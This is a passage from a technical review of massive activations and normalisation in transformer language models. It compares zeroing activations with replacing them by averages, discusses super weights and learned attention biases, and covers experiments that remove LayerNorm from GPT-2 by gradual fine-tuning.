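As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, which did no harm. This control is weak because it changes each value by only about 0.2, whereas zeroing a massive activation changes it by up to 2,600. Replacing massive activations with their averages is a better comparison. In LLaMA2-7B, this typically shifts the largest activation by about 141, hundreds of times the median magnitude, and the model still works. A large change to a massive activation is therefore harmless if the value stays near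 its usual level.

The contrast between the two interventions separates two things a value can contribute. Write a massive activation as

$$a=m+\delta,$$

where $m$ is its average over many texts and $\delta$ is the part that depends on the current text. Setting $a$ to its average removes only $\delta$, and setting it to zero removes $m$ as well. LLaMA 2 hardly uses $\delta$, so these values tell later layers almost nothing about the text, but it cannot work without $m$.

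### The worked vector without its large values

The earlier vector has two coordinates of 1,000 and 4,094 coordinates of magnitude 1. Zeroing the two large values lowers the root mean square from about 22.1 to about 1, so RMSNorm returns the ordinary coordinates 22 times larger. The output still has length 64 but points in a different direction.

| Change to the hidden state | Large values after RMSNorm | Other values after RMSNorm | Cosine similarity to the original output |
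|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 0.045 | 1 |
| Both large values raised by 5.5% | 45.2 | 0.043 | 0.99999 |
| One large value raised by 5.5% | 46.4 and 44.0 | 0.044 | 0.9996 |
| Both large values set to zero | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |

Before zeroing, the token's attention key was about $45.2\,(w_a+w_b)$ in every text. With the large values gone, the key depends on the token's ordinary coordinates, so later queries no longer match it as they did before. Suppose a head gave 90 percent of its attention to this token and split the rest among 63 others. If the token's score drops to the same level as theirs, their combined share rises from 10 to 98 percent, and their contribution to the head's output grows almost tenfold. The head had added little to the residual stream, but now it adds a substantial vector.

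The table also shows that RMSNorm removes nearly all of a change that scales both large values by the same factor. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations keep almost fixed ratios to each other, so RMSNorm would have removed much of $\delta$ before the next block's computation anyway. This is partly why replacing the activations with their average is harmless.

Losing a massive activation can evidently do damage even when the ordinary coordinates aren't rescaled. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023) in which zeroing a single normalisation weight wrecked LLaMA2-13B. The weight was at coordinate 2100, one of the two that hold that model's massive activations. Zeroing it removes the coordinate after the division, so the other coordinates in that layer keep their usual size. However, it also removes coordinate 2100 from the input of tokens without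 massive activations.

### Models that survive zeroing

Sun and colleagues tested only two language models this way. Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on 17 models with massive activations and found that many tolerate zeroing. The table shows WikiText perplexity for ten of these models, with the usual start-of-text marker included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
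| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity into the thousands or higher in six models, 10- to 25-fold in three, and by about 11 percent or less in the other eight. GPT-2 is in this last group, even though removing its normalisation breaks it immediately. The worst results were worse than giving every item in the vocabulary the same probability. For Mistral-7B, equal probabilities would give a perplexity of about 33,000. The zeroed model's perplexity was higher, so it must have given high probability to wrong tokens.

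Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail, but they noticed a weak tendency for damage to be worse where the large values appear abruptly, stay constant and then vanish abruptly. This could be because the values grow back in other models. Owen and colleagues zeroed them only where they first appeared, and in Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B massive activations build up over many layers, so later blocks could restore most of what zeroing removed. BERT's later LayerNorms can similarly regenerate an outlier zeroed in the first layer. Owen and colleagues write that zeroing effectively eliminated the massive activations, but an unchanged perplexity can't confirm that. Small effects in these models are therefore weak evidence that massive activations are dispensable.

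Three Gemma models develop massive activations only when the text begins with the start marker. Leaving out the marker raised the WikiText perplexity of Gemma-2-9B from 6.38 to 122.60, while zeroing its massive activations raised it to 7.09. Unless the zeroed values reappeared, most of the damage from omitting the marker must have another cause, such as input unlike the training data.

Setting massive activations to their average left WikiText perplexity almost unchanged in all 17 models. Owen and colleagues computed the averages on other text, separately for first and later tokens. Using averages raised perplexity most when they omitted the start marker, by 2.5 to 7.4 percent in Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, depending on the text. In these two models, massive activations also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", so a single average for all later tokens may fit less well.

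Two papers from 2026 extend the comparison to newer models. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the token with the massive activation. Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 49.2 percent on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics, and from 86.7 to 29.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions. Zeroing random coordinates of the same token also reduced the scores, to 56.0 and 57.5 percent. Sun and colleagues had found their random control harmless, but they zeroed only a handful of coordinates. Shi and colleagues zeroed a fixed proportion of the token's coordinates, and a random selection can include the massive ones.

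*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In these models, replacing the large values with an average was also harmful. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, perplexity was 14.73 with the four spike coordinates zeroed and 14.88 with them set to a channel mean. Zeroing four random coordinates instead gave a perplexity of 9.50, which is close to normal.

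This result seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, probably because the two experiments used different averages. The hybrid-model experiment calculated its averages from the preceding context alone. If it averaged each coordinate over all the tokens in that context, a value of 1,000 at one token and near zero at 1,023 others would average about 1. Replacing 1,000 with 1 is almost the same as zeroing it. Sun and colleagues averaged the massive value itself across texts, which preserves its size.

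### Outlier dimensions and single weights

Dettmers and colleagues zeroed outlier dimensions two years before Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations. Removing at most seven outlier dimensions increased perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for seven random dimensions. An increase that large would raise a perplexity of 13 to between 90 and 145. Removing the outlier dimensions also reduced the share of attention each token gives to the token it attends to most, from about 40 to 20 percent, while removing random dimensions reduced it by at most 0.3 percentage points. They measured each layer separately, using the normal attention weights everywhere else, so errors didn't accumulate from earlier layers.

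This experiment only zeroes dimensions, so it shows that the outlier dimensions matter but not whether a constant could replace them. The answer may differ from the one for massive activations, because an outlier dimension has large values at many tokens, and the variation between them could carry information. In BERT, for example, these values correlate with word frequency.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the large activation to the weights that produce it. In the original Llama-7B, one weight in the output matrix of an early feed-forward block is largely responsible. They called it a super weight and compared removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights.

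| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | C4 perplexity | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14% | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 50.09% | 476.23 | 720.57 |

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports the same collapse in all five models tested with Yu and colleagues' published coordinates. It also confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, since removing the largest weights had no effect.

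The last row of the table shows a test of whether the weight matters only because it creates a massive activation. Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the activation recovers about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven tasks match the intact model's to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31 percent. Measured by the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), it is only about 10 percent on both collections of text.

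Yu and colleagues note that a super weight should affect the same coordinate in every token, so restoring one token's activation does not restore the weight's effects on the others. Their experiment therefore gives reason not to attribute all of the weight's effects to the massive activation.

Removing the weight also shrank the massive activation by only 75 percent, which seems too little to cause a collapse if RMSNorm's output depends little on the activation's size. In the worked vector, the normalised output keeps a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original when both large values fall from 1,000 to 250, but only 0.86 when just one of them does. A super weight writes to a single coordinate, which in LLaMA2-7B is 2533, one of the two that Sun and colleagues identified. The collapse may therefore come partly from a change in the ratio between the large values, though Yu and colleagues did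 not test this.

Without its super weight, Llama-7B favours common tokens, as BERT does without its outliers. The probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4 percent probability, while the model without the super weight gave its highest probability, 9.0 percent, to "the".

### A constant can still be a learned function

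Replacing a value with its average tests only whether variation in that value matters. A model can still learn in training to depend on a constant. The bias of a linear layer, for example, is the same for every input, but deleting it can ruin a model. Sun and colleagues interpret massive activations in this way, as "fixed but important biases", and Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them "implicit parameters".

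To see what this bias does, Sun and colleagues split the output of attention for token $t$ into two sums,

$$y_t=\sum_{s\in C}a_{ts}v_s+\sum_{s\notin C}a_{ts}v_s,$$

where $C$ contains the tokens with massive activations, and $a_{ts}$ and $v_s$ are again attention weights and value vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was nearly identical for every later token and very similar across different texts. In effect, attention adds a fixed vector to its output.

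If the model uses massive activations to provide a fixed key and a fixed addition, supplying both directly should make the activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\,k']}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_h$ is the size of the head. A GPT-2 trained with this change developed no massive activations and directed most of its attention to the extra key. A standard GPT-2 and one with a learned extra token at the start of each text did develop them. All three predicted text equally well. (The reported perplexity of 3.04 is probably a loss, equivalent to a perplexity of about 21.)

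Three simpler changes did not prevent massive activations. One fixed the extra key and value at zero, another added an extra coordinate to the queries and keys, and a third added a learned constant to each head's output. The failure of the third suggests that adding a constant isn't enough and that the model also needs an extra key to receive surplus attention. The variants did not include a learned key with a value fixed at zero, which would have shown whether the key alone is enough.

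Owen and colleagues reproduced the reduction in GPT-2, though their modified model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. In a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, adding the extra key and value didn't reduce the largest activation, which was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 50.3 to 49.6 percent. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start marker. An explicit bias can therefore replace massive activations in a small GPT-2, but a trained model doesn't always use it that way.

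Combining the extra key and value with a method that rescales the weight matrices during training to keep their variance near a target worked better. The largest activation fell to 158, about 230 times the median, and was no longer massive by the usual definition. Accuracy rose to 52.0 percent. Rescaling without the extra key and value gave 52.5 percent, so the improvement came from the rescaling. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens in both models.

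Image models provide cleaner evidence that a constant can be useful. Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Other researchers had proposed that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's entire hidden state, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet classification stayed at 87.0 percent in the largest of four models and changed by at most 0.2 points in the others. The registers evidently contribute little information about the particular image, even though one register in the largest model has massive activations and receives most of the classification token's attention.

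The harm from zeroing is a poor measure of how useful such a constant is, because zeroing also gives later layers an input they never received in training. In the worked vector, it both removes the sink's key and enlarges the token's ordinary coordinates 22-fold. Models trained without massive activations can perform just as well, so the function of these activations is either replaceable or unnecessary when the model can adapt to their absence during training. LLaMA 2 cannot adapt in this way because the activations are zeroed after its training has finished.

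## Removing normalisation from a trained GPT-2

Removing GPT-2's normalisation does far more damage than zeroing its massive activations, which hardly changes its perplexity. When Heimersheim froze the scale of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either became NaN ("not a number", usually a sign of numerical overflow) or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning did not bring it back down. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,257 vocabulary items the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

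Freezing the layers gradually worked much better. After fine-tuning on roughly 500 million tokens, a GPT-2 Small with no working LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. A control model that kept its LayerNorms reached 2.966 after the same amount of fine-tuning.

### Why one constant does not fit every token

Heimersheim first described the method in a blog post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*. He explains there that he hoped a fixed number could replace each token's standard deviation, because most tokens have similar standard deviations. The first token and the end-of-text marker are the exceptions.

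The vector with two coordinates of 1,000 and 4,094 of magnitude 1 shows what freezing does to such an exception. Its root mean square is 22.1, while that of an ordinary token without the large values is 1. Suppose an experimenter freezes the scale at 1. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a model:

| | Divided by its own scale, 22.1 | Divided by a frozen scale of 1 | Growth |
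|---|---|---|---|
| Large values entering the block | 45.2 | 1,000 | 22-fold |
| Other values entering the block | 0.045 | 1 | 22-fold |
| Attention score of this token for a given query | $s$ | $22s$ | 22-fold |
| Length of its value vector | $\lVert v\rVert$ | $22\lVert v\rVert$ | 22-fold |
| Quadratic feed-forward response | $r$ | $489r$ | about 490-fold |

The input keeps its direction but is too long, and softmax turns this error into a different pattern of attention. In a head where 63 other tokens all have a score of 0, a first token with a score of 1 receives 4 percent of the attention. Multiplying its score by 22 raises that share to almost 100 percent. If its score is −1, the same multiplication lowers its share from 0.6 percent to almost zero. Each head then attends either to the first token alone or not to it at all. Heads that used the first token as a sink also stop being harmless,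 because its value vector, which is normally short, is now 22 times longer.

Averaging over all tokens hardly helps. In a text of 1,024 tokens with one such vector, the average scale is 1.02, so the first token is still almost 22 times too large. A compromise scale of 4.7 would make the first token 4.7 times too large and all the others 4.7 times too small.

The example exaggerates the problem for GPT-2 in two ways. The output of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks grows roughly in proportion to a large input, rather than quadratically as in Llama-style blocks. The mismatch in scale is also smaller, since the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium is about ten times that of the other tokens.

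These errors matter more when every layer is frozen. If only one is frozen, the block after it adds an output of the wrong size to the residual stream, but the next LayerNorm still divides by the stream's new standard deviation. The next block receives an input of normal size, though its direction is somewhat wrong. With every layer frozen, nothing corrects the size. If each of GPT-2 Small's 24 blocks increased an excess by half, the excess would grow about 17,000-fold by the end. This growth rate is invented, but it shows how the loss could become NaN even though no single layer is wrong by more than about a factor of ten.

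### Removing the layers one at a time

GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the output. Heimersheim treated the LayerNorm before each attention block as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so that he could freeze them at different times. The model first trained for about 200 steps with everything intact. His best run then followed this schedule, with each step covering 491,520 tokens:

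| What changed | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Froze the LayerNorms before the feed-forward blocks, first layer to last | 200 to 420, one every 20 steps |
| Froze those for queries and keys, first layer to last | 440 to 660, one every 20 steps |
| Froze those for values, first layer to last | 680 to 1,010, one every 30 steps |
| Froze the final LayerNorm | 1,040 |
| Dropped the separate constant for end-of-text markers | 1,060 |
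| Dropped the separate constant for the first position | 1,160 |

The values came after the queries and keys because freezing the values' scale seemed to disturb the model more. Heimersheim does not explain why. A possible reason, based on the formulas, is that queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, which always lie between 0 and 1, whereas an error in a value vector reaches the residual stream at full size.

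He calculated two constants from 16 OpenWebText prompts, $\bar\sigma_0$ from the first tokens and $\bar\sigma$ from all the rest. Every frozen layer used $\bar\sigma_0$ at the first position, and the layers for the values also used it at end-of-text markers. In the worked example, a separate first-position constant of 22.1 would solve the problem completely, because it gives the same output as RMSNorm. The model had most of the fine-tuning period to adapt to fixed scales before these special cases were removed and it had to use a single constant. The best model trained for only 40 more steps, or about 20 million tokens, after the last special case was removed.

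The loss jumped at many of the removals, sometimes to about 20, and then recovered. To see whether avoiding the jumps would help, Heimersheim did another run in which no two removals happened at the same step. The large jumps disappeared, but the final loss was 3.006, slightly worse than in the best run.

An early run is harder to reconcile with the claim that freezing everything at once breaks GPT-2 beyond repair. At step 50, Heimersheim froze all the LayerNorms before attention and feed-forward blocks, leaving only the final one, and the model still recovered to a loss of 3.130. The run also kept the separate constants until step 200. Either the remaining LayerNorm or the separate constants could explain the recovery, and Heimersheim did not test them separately. The final loss was still well above that of the other runs, which all reached 3.014 or lower.

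On The Pile, a more varied collection that includes program code and legal documents, the best model had a loss of 2.900, compared with 2.850 for the control. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. On HellaSwag the model scored 29.5 percent. He compares this with 30.0 percent for the original GPT-2 Small, but in his table 30.0 is the control's score and the original scored 29.6. These scores are little evidence either way, because guessing would score 25 percent.

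The result on OpenWebText has to be judged against the control. The model without LayerNorm has a lower loss there than the original GPT-2 Small (3.095), but that improvement came from fine-tuning on similar text, and the control improved more.

### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues repeated the removal on all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They kept Heimersheim's order but changed how they set the constant. In their version of FakeLN, it is the average standard deviation over a whole batch:

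$$\bar\sigma=\frac{1}{BS}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sigma_{b,s},$$

where $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation at position $s$ of text $b$ in a batch of $B$ texts with $S$ tokens each. Heimersheim had calculated his constants in advance, but standard deviations drift during fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues recalculated $\bar\sigma$ for every batch and fixed it at the moment they froze the layer. For the two larger models, they smoothed it over successive batches. Their formula has no separate constant for the first position.

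They dealt with the first token through the training objective instead. To the usual loss they added

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_{b,s}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

which penalises tokens whose standard deviation differs from a target $\hat\sigma$. The target is the average over ordinary tokens, leaving out the first position and end-of-text markers, but the penalty applies to every token. It therefore pushes the first token towards the scale of the others and puts little pressure on the others to move. Baroni and colleagues applied it only at the final LayerNorm, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 for the smaller models and 0.01 for GPT-2 XL.

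The next table compares each finished model with a control that kept its LayerNorms and was fine-tuned for just as long. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out every text containing a token that never appears in OpenWebText.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, without LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
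| Small | 157 million | 3.013 | 3.080 (+0.067) | 2.811 | 2.876 (+0.065) |
| Medium | 259 million | 2.739 | 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.572 | 2.635 (+0.063) |
| Large | 310 million | 2.624 | 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.507 | 2.516 (+0.009) |
| XL | 413 million | 2.480 | 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.382 | 2.399 (+0.017) |

Baroni and colleagues report larger gaps on the filtered Pile, from 0.025 to 0.096, because they compare each model with the best alternative. On that text the best alternative is always the original GPT-2, so these gaps also include the effect of fine-tuning on OpenWebText. For GPT-2 Large, the control is already 0.073 worse than the original, which accounts for most of the reported gap of 0.081.

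The performance gap from removing normalisation doesn't grow with model size in this family, even though the number of parameters grew twelvefold and the fine-tuning data less than threefold. Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but the gap stayed about the same throughout, and they conclude that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. The fine-tuning recipe may also affect the gap. On OpenWebText, Heimersheim's best GPT-2 Small was 0.034 behind its control, half the gap in the table, though he used almost four times as many tokens.

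The table also includes only successful runs. An early version of the procedure without the extra loss term worked for GPT-2 Small but failed to scale to the larger models, and GPT-2 Large and XL needed many adjustments to the training settings. Some runs failed, most often because gradients exploded while the researchers were freezing the LayerNorms for the values. In some experiments, they could freeze all the feed-forward LayerNorms at once, or all those for queries and keys, but they always had to freeze those for the values gradually.

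The gradient account of massive activations offers a possible explanation. LayerNorm damps the gradients that attention sinks concentrate on the first token, but a frozen LayerNorm divides every token's gradient by the same constant. For the worked vector, freezing the scale at 1 would make the gradient passing through 22 times larger. Baroni and colleagues likewise attribute gradient spikes to differences in norm between positions, but they did not measure gradients separately for the first token.

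### The first token after removal

Removing LayerNorm also changes the hidden states. Baroni and colleagues measured the norm (length) of each token's hidden state in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 texts. In the original model and the control, the first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer, close to ten times the norm of other tokens. The jump came from attention, whereas in Llama 2 7B a feed-forward block creates the large values. In the model without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

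No coordinate can be larger than the norm of its vector, so this model cannot have activations in the thousands at the first token. Fine-tuning alone didn't remove them, since the control model still had them. The extra loss term isn't needed to remove them, because Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. They suggest that the model evens out its norms because the blocks were trained on inputs of a standard size, which the frozen layers no longer provide. The loss of gradient damping may also contribute. A large norm reduces the gradient only if the layer divides by the token's own scale, so after freezing, it has the drawbacks described above without this benefit.

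Attention sinks mostly remained, with the sink rate falling from 55.3 percent in the original model (95 percent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 percent (42.0 to 48.5). The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but it is small compared with the seven- to twelvefold reduction in the first token's peak norm. Baroni and colleagues give no sink rate for the control, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning.

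This agrees with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' finding that some models they trained from scratch had sinks without massive activations. GPT-2 has another way to make the first token recognisable, because it adds a learned vector for each position. These vectors probably explain why GPT2-XL kept most of its sinks on Gu and colleagues' texts of identical tokens. The first position's vector could give the first token a distinctive key whatever the token's norm, though nobody seems to have tested this in the models without LayerNorm.

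### A mean loss of 130

The one very bad result for GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm is its mean loss on the unfiltered Pile, which is 130.2, compared with 2.47 for the control and 2.44 for the original. By two other measures on the same data, the model works almost normally. Its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, and these medians correspond to probabilities of 34 and 36 percent for the correct token. The range that holds 99.9 percent of the individual losses ends at 48.6, compared with 43.0 for the original.

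Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean loss to three of the 10,000 texts. Three texts can raise the mean from about 2.5 to 130 only if their loss averages more than 400,000 per token. The highest values were around 5 million. A loss of 400,000 means the model gave the correct token a probability of $e^{-400{,}000}$.

The loss first exceeded 50 at a form feed (an old control character for starting a new page) in one text, at a tab in another and at a line break in the third. Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to characters and combinations that don't occur in OpenWebText, the dataset used to adapt the model to fixed scales. Unfamiliar tokens can't be the whole explanation, because tabs occurred more than four million times in a sample of one million texts from The Pile, yet the model failed this badly on only three of 10,000 texts.

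One of the three, a piece of program code, shows how the failure develops. The loss was 51 at the first tab and then mostly returned to ordinary values for more than a hundred tokens. It then jumped to about 600,000 and stayed in the thousands or higher for the rest of the printed sequence. This looks like runaway growth. If one token's hidden state becomes far too large, later tokens that attend to it receive oversized values, and no layer scales them back down. Baroni and colleagues don't report the norms in these texts, so this is a guess. The original GPT-2 XL could not produce such losses, because its final LayerNorm limits the size of the vector used to compute the word scores.

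Removing normalisation does not always cause such failures. Kanavalau and colleagues removed all the LayerNorms from GPT-2 XL with their gated method and obtained a mean loss of 2.65 on The Pile.

GPT-2 Large may have a milder form of the problem. Without LayerNorm it is 0.127 worse than its control on the full Pile, but only 0.009 worse on the filtered version. The small gaps in the earlier table therefore hold for text resembling the fine-tuning data, but are much weaker evidence of how the models perform on text with unfamiliar characters, which the filter removes.

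### Beyond GPT-2

All the successful removals from trained models described so far involve GPT-2, which is older and smaller than current language models and differs from them in design. Baroni, Khara and colleagues added "Small" to their paper's title for the ICLR conference, and the new title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fits the evidence better than the original.

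The closest thing to a new case is the modified GPT-2 in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026). Somani wanted a model whose properties a computer can prove, and LayerNorm's square root and division make such proofs difficult. He trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size whose attention can give unimportant tokens a weight of exactly zero, and whose feed-forward blocks use an activation function made of two straight lines. He then removed all 25 LayerNorms in a separate run of 5,000 steps, and the loss on OpenWebText rose from 3.197 to 3.206. This increase may understate how much removal hurts the model, because Somani compares the result with the model before those extra steps. Perplexity on WikiText improved from 57.2 to 52.5, and he says the extra training may be part of the reason.

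Somani had also trained models from scratch with a replacement for LayerNorm that is easier to analyse. Their losses were 3.318 and 3.330, so removing LayerNorm after training raised the loss less than training without it from the start, at least with this replacement.

No comparable result appears to exist for a trained Llama, Qwen or Mistral model. Kanavalau and colleagues used Llama-style feed-forward blocks in some models, but those had at most 30 million parameters, and the researchers removed normalisation during the models' original training. They also say they did not test the large outliers found in modern language models.

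Those outliers could make removal much harder. In the LLaMA2-7B layer described by Sun and colleagues, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. That activation alone gives its token a root mean square of at least 41. An ordinary token has a root mean square of about 0.3 if the other values roughly follow a normal distribution. Scaling by a constant that suits ordinary tokens would make this token's input more than 100 times too large, and a quadratic feed-forward response more than 10,000 times too large. In GPT-2 Medium, the mismatch is only about tenfold.

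Heimersheim's separate constant for the first position would also cover fewer of the difficult tokens in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, because massive activations in these models are not confined to the first token. An experimenter would have to know in advance which tokens need the separate constant, or train the model to stop producing massive activations before freezing the layers.

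## Whether outliers are the cause of the breakage

Freezing the scale of GPT-2's LayerNorms makes the first token's input to a block about ten times too large, and it also breaks the model. The claim that the first fact explains the second has four steps:

1. A few tokens have a far larger scale than the rest.
2. The weights after each normalisation layer learned from inputs that the layer had already rescaled.
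3. With the scale frozen, those few tokens reach the weights at the wrong size.
4. This mismatch, rather than something else that freezing changes, makes the model fail.

The argument applies to massive activations but hardly to outlier dimensions, because only differences in scale between tokens can cause a mismatch. A coordinate with the same large value in every token raises every token's variance by about the same amount, and the frozen constant already includes that amount.

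Researchers have directly measured the first step, a jump in the first token's norm. Baroni and colleagues found it in GPT-2 Medium, and it also occurs in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small and in layers 7 to 13 of GPT-2 XL. The gap is wider in newer models, where Shi and colleagues report that the amplified token reaches hundreds or even thousands of times the level of the others.

The second step is true by construction, though nobody seems to have measured how large an error each block tolerates. The third follows from the formula for a frozen layer, whose output (apart from the bias) is off by the factor $\sigma/\bar\sigma$. The fourth step is the causal claim, and it has only indirect support. The slides for Baroni and colleagues' 2026 conference talk still listed the causes of instability during removal as an open question.

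### Evidence from the first token

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim reports that he could not freeze the LayerNorms for the values until he gave end-of-text markers a separate constant, as he did for the first token. Both kinds of token have unusually large standard deviations, so they should need special treatment if outliers cause the breakage.

Heimersheim himself questioned this evidence. The constant he used for end-of-text markers was the average for first tokens, which should not fit them well. He wondered how much of the benefit came simply from dividing by a larger number. If that was enough, the markers' inputs had to be smaller but did not have to be scaled correctly.

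Baroni and colleagues later found that a bug had kept the original method from applying the first-position treatment correctly. Removing normalisation went more smoothly after they fixed it. But when they dropped the first-position treatment at the end of fine-tuning, the loss almost always jumped and never recovered. Dropping it directly changes the scaling of very few tokens in each text, so this is the best evidence that a mismatch at those tokens can break GPT-2 by itself. However, the evidence comes from a partly fine-tuned model, and the researchers do not separate the immediate damage from the training failure that followed.

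Heimersheim's own five reported runs all survived the same step. The bug might explain the difference. If the first token never had the right constant in those runs, the model may already have adapted by the time he dropped the constant, but this is a guess.

The bug also weakens the evidence from the run in which Heimersheim froze every LayerNorm except the final one at step 50 and the loss recovered to 3.130. The separate constants in that run may not have worked as intended, and the final LayerNorm stayed active for another 250 steps. Heimersheim does not say whether he also used separate constants in the attempts that never recovered. If he did, a mismatch at the first token is a poor explanation for those failures.

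After normalisation is removed, the first token's norm is close to that of other tokens, even without an extra loss term to encourage this. The outlier account predicts this change, because a model with fixed scales cannot easily handle one token that is ten times too large. But if outliers exist to rescale other values, as Qiu and colleagues propose, they would have no use without normalisation and would disappear whether or not they had caused the initial failure.

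### Ordinary tokens and compounding errors

Ordinary tokens also differ in scale. Heimersheim describes the variation as small but gives no figure. Baroni and colleagues found that fine-tuning became unstable when they calculated the frozen constant from very small batches, presumably because some of those batches were unrepresentative. A bad constant gives every token the wrong scale, which can cause problems that have little to do with outliers. GPT-2 XL's extreme losses after normalisation was removed also began at form feeds, tabs and line breaks, not at the first token.

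Norms also grow with depth, but this matters mainly when an experimenter deletes a normalisation layer rather than freezing it. Each frozen layer has its own constant, which reflects the typical scale at that depth, whereas deletion fixes the scale at 1. In GPT-2 Medium, a typical norm of about 400 over 1,024 coordinates corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12, so deletion would make ordinary tokens' inputs about 12 times too large. Freezing causes an error of roughly the same size at the first token.

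Changing all the layers together removes a correction that normalisation provides for every token. Suppose a hidden state of length $x$ is too long by a small fraction $e$, and the next block adds an output of length $f$ in the same direction. With normalisation, the error in the input doesn't affect the block's output. With a frozen scale, an output proportional to the input grows by the same fraction. The relative length after the block is therefore

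$$\text{normalised: }\frac{(1+e)x+f}{x+f}=1+e\,\frac{x}{x+f},\qquad
\text{frozen: }\frac{(1+e)x+(1+e)f}{x+f}=1+e.$$

If every block adds 10 percent to the length, normalisation reduces the error to a tenth of its original size over 24 blocks, while freezing leaves it unchanged. If the output instead grows with the square of the input, as it can in Llama-style feed-forward blocks, a small error grows about eightfold with freezing. Real block outputs are less closely aligned with the residual stream, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

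*LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes a related effect in models that apply the same block repeatedly. LayerNorm makes the block less sensitive to changes in its input as activations grow. GPT-2 does not loop, but its LayerNorms also become less sensitive as the standard deviation grows.

Outliers and compounding errors can both contribute to the same failure. A massive activation introduces a large error, and the lack of normalisation lets that error persist or grow. Smaller errors at ordinary tokens would persist too, but it is unknown whether they would be enough to break GPT-2.

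### Failing at once and failing to recover

Exploding gradients can explain why fine-tuning fails to repair a model, but not why the model fails in the first place. Heimersheim notes that GPT-2 "absolutely does not work" with linearised LayerNorms before any fine-tuning, when gradients play no part.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* reports that freezing one layer or a small group typically raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, sometimes to about 5, and that the loss came back down within 10 to 100 steps. The model could absorb the changes in stages, but changing too much at once could make the loss jump to around 8, and it then usually stayed high.

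The two kinds of failure also occurred at different layers. Baroni and colleagues saw the largest jumps in loss when they froze the LayerNorms before feed-forward blocks, but gradients exploded most often when they froze the ones for the values. Some explosions built up over several steps and others happened in a single step. Leaving more time between removals helped with the gradual explosions.

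Baroni and colleagues believe that both kinds arise from a mismatch between the frozen standard deviation and the actual one. This explanation is close to the outlier account, but broader. Two of their more helpful changes, larger batches and a running average, improve the estimate for all tokens without treating the first token differently.

### The final layer and the size of the word scores

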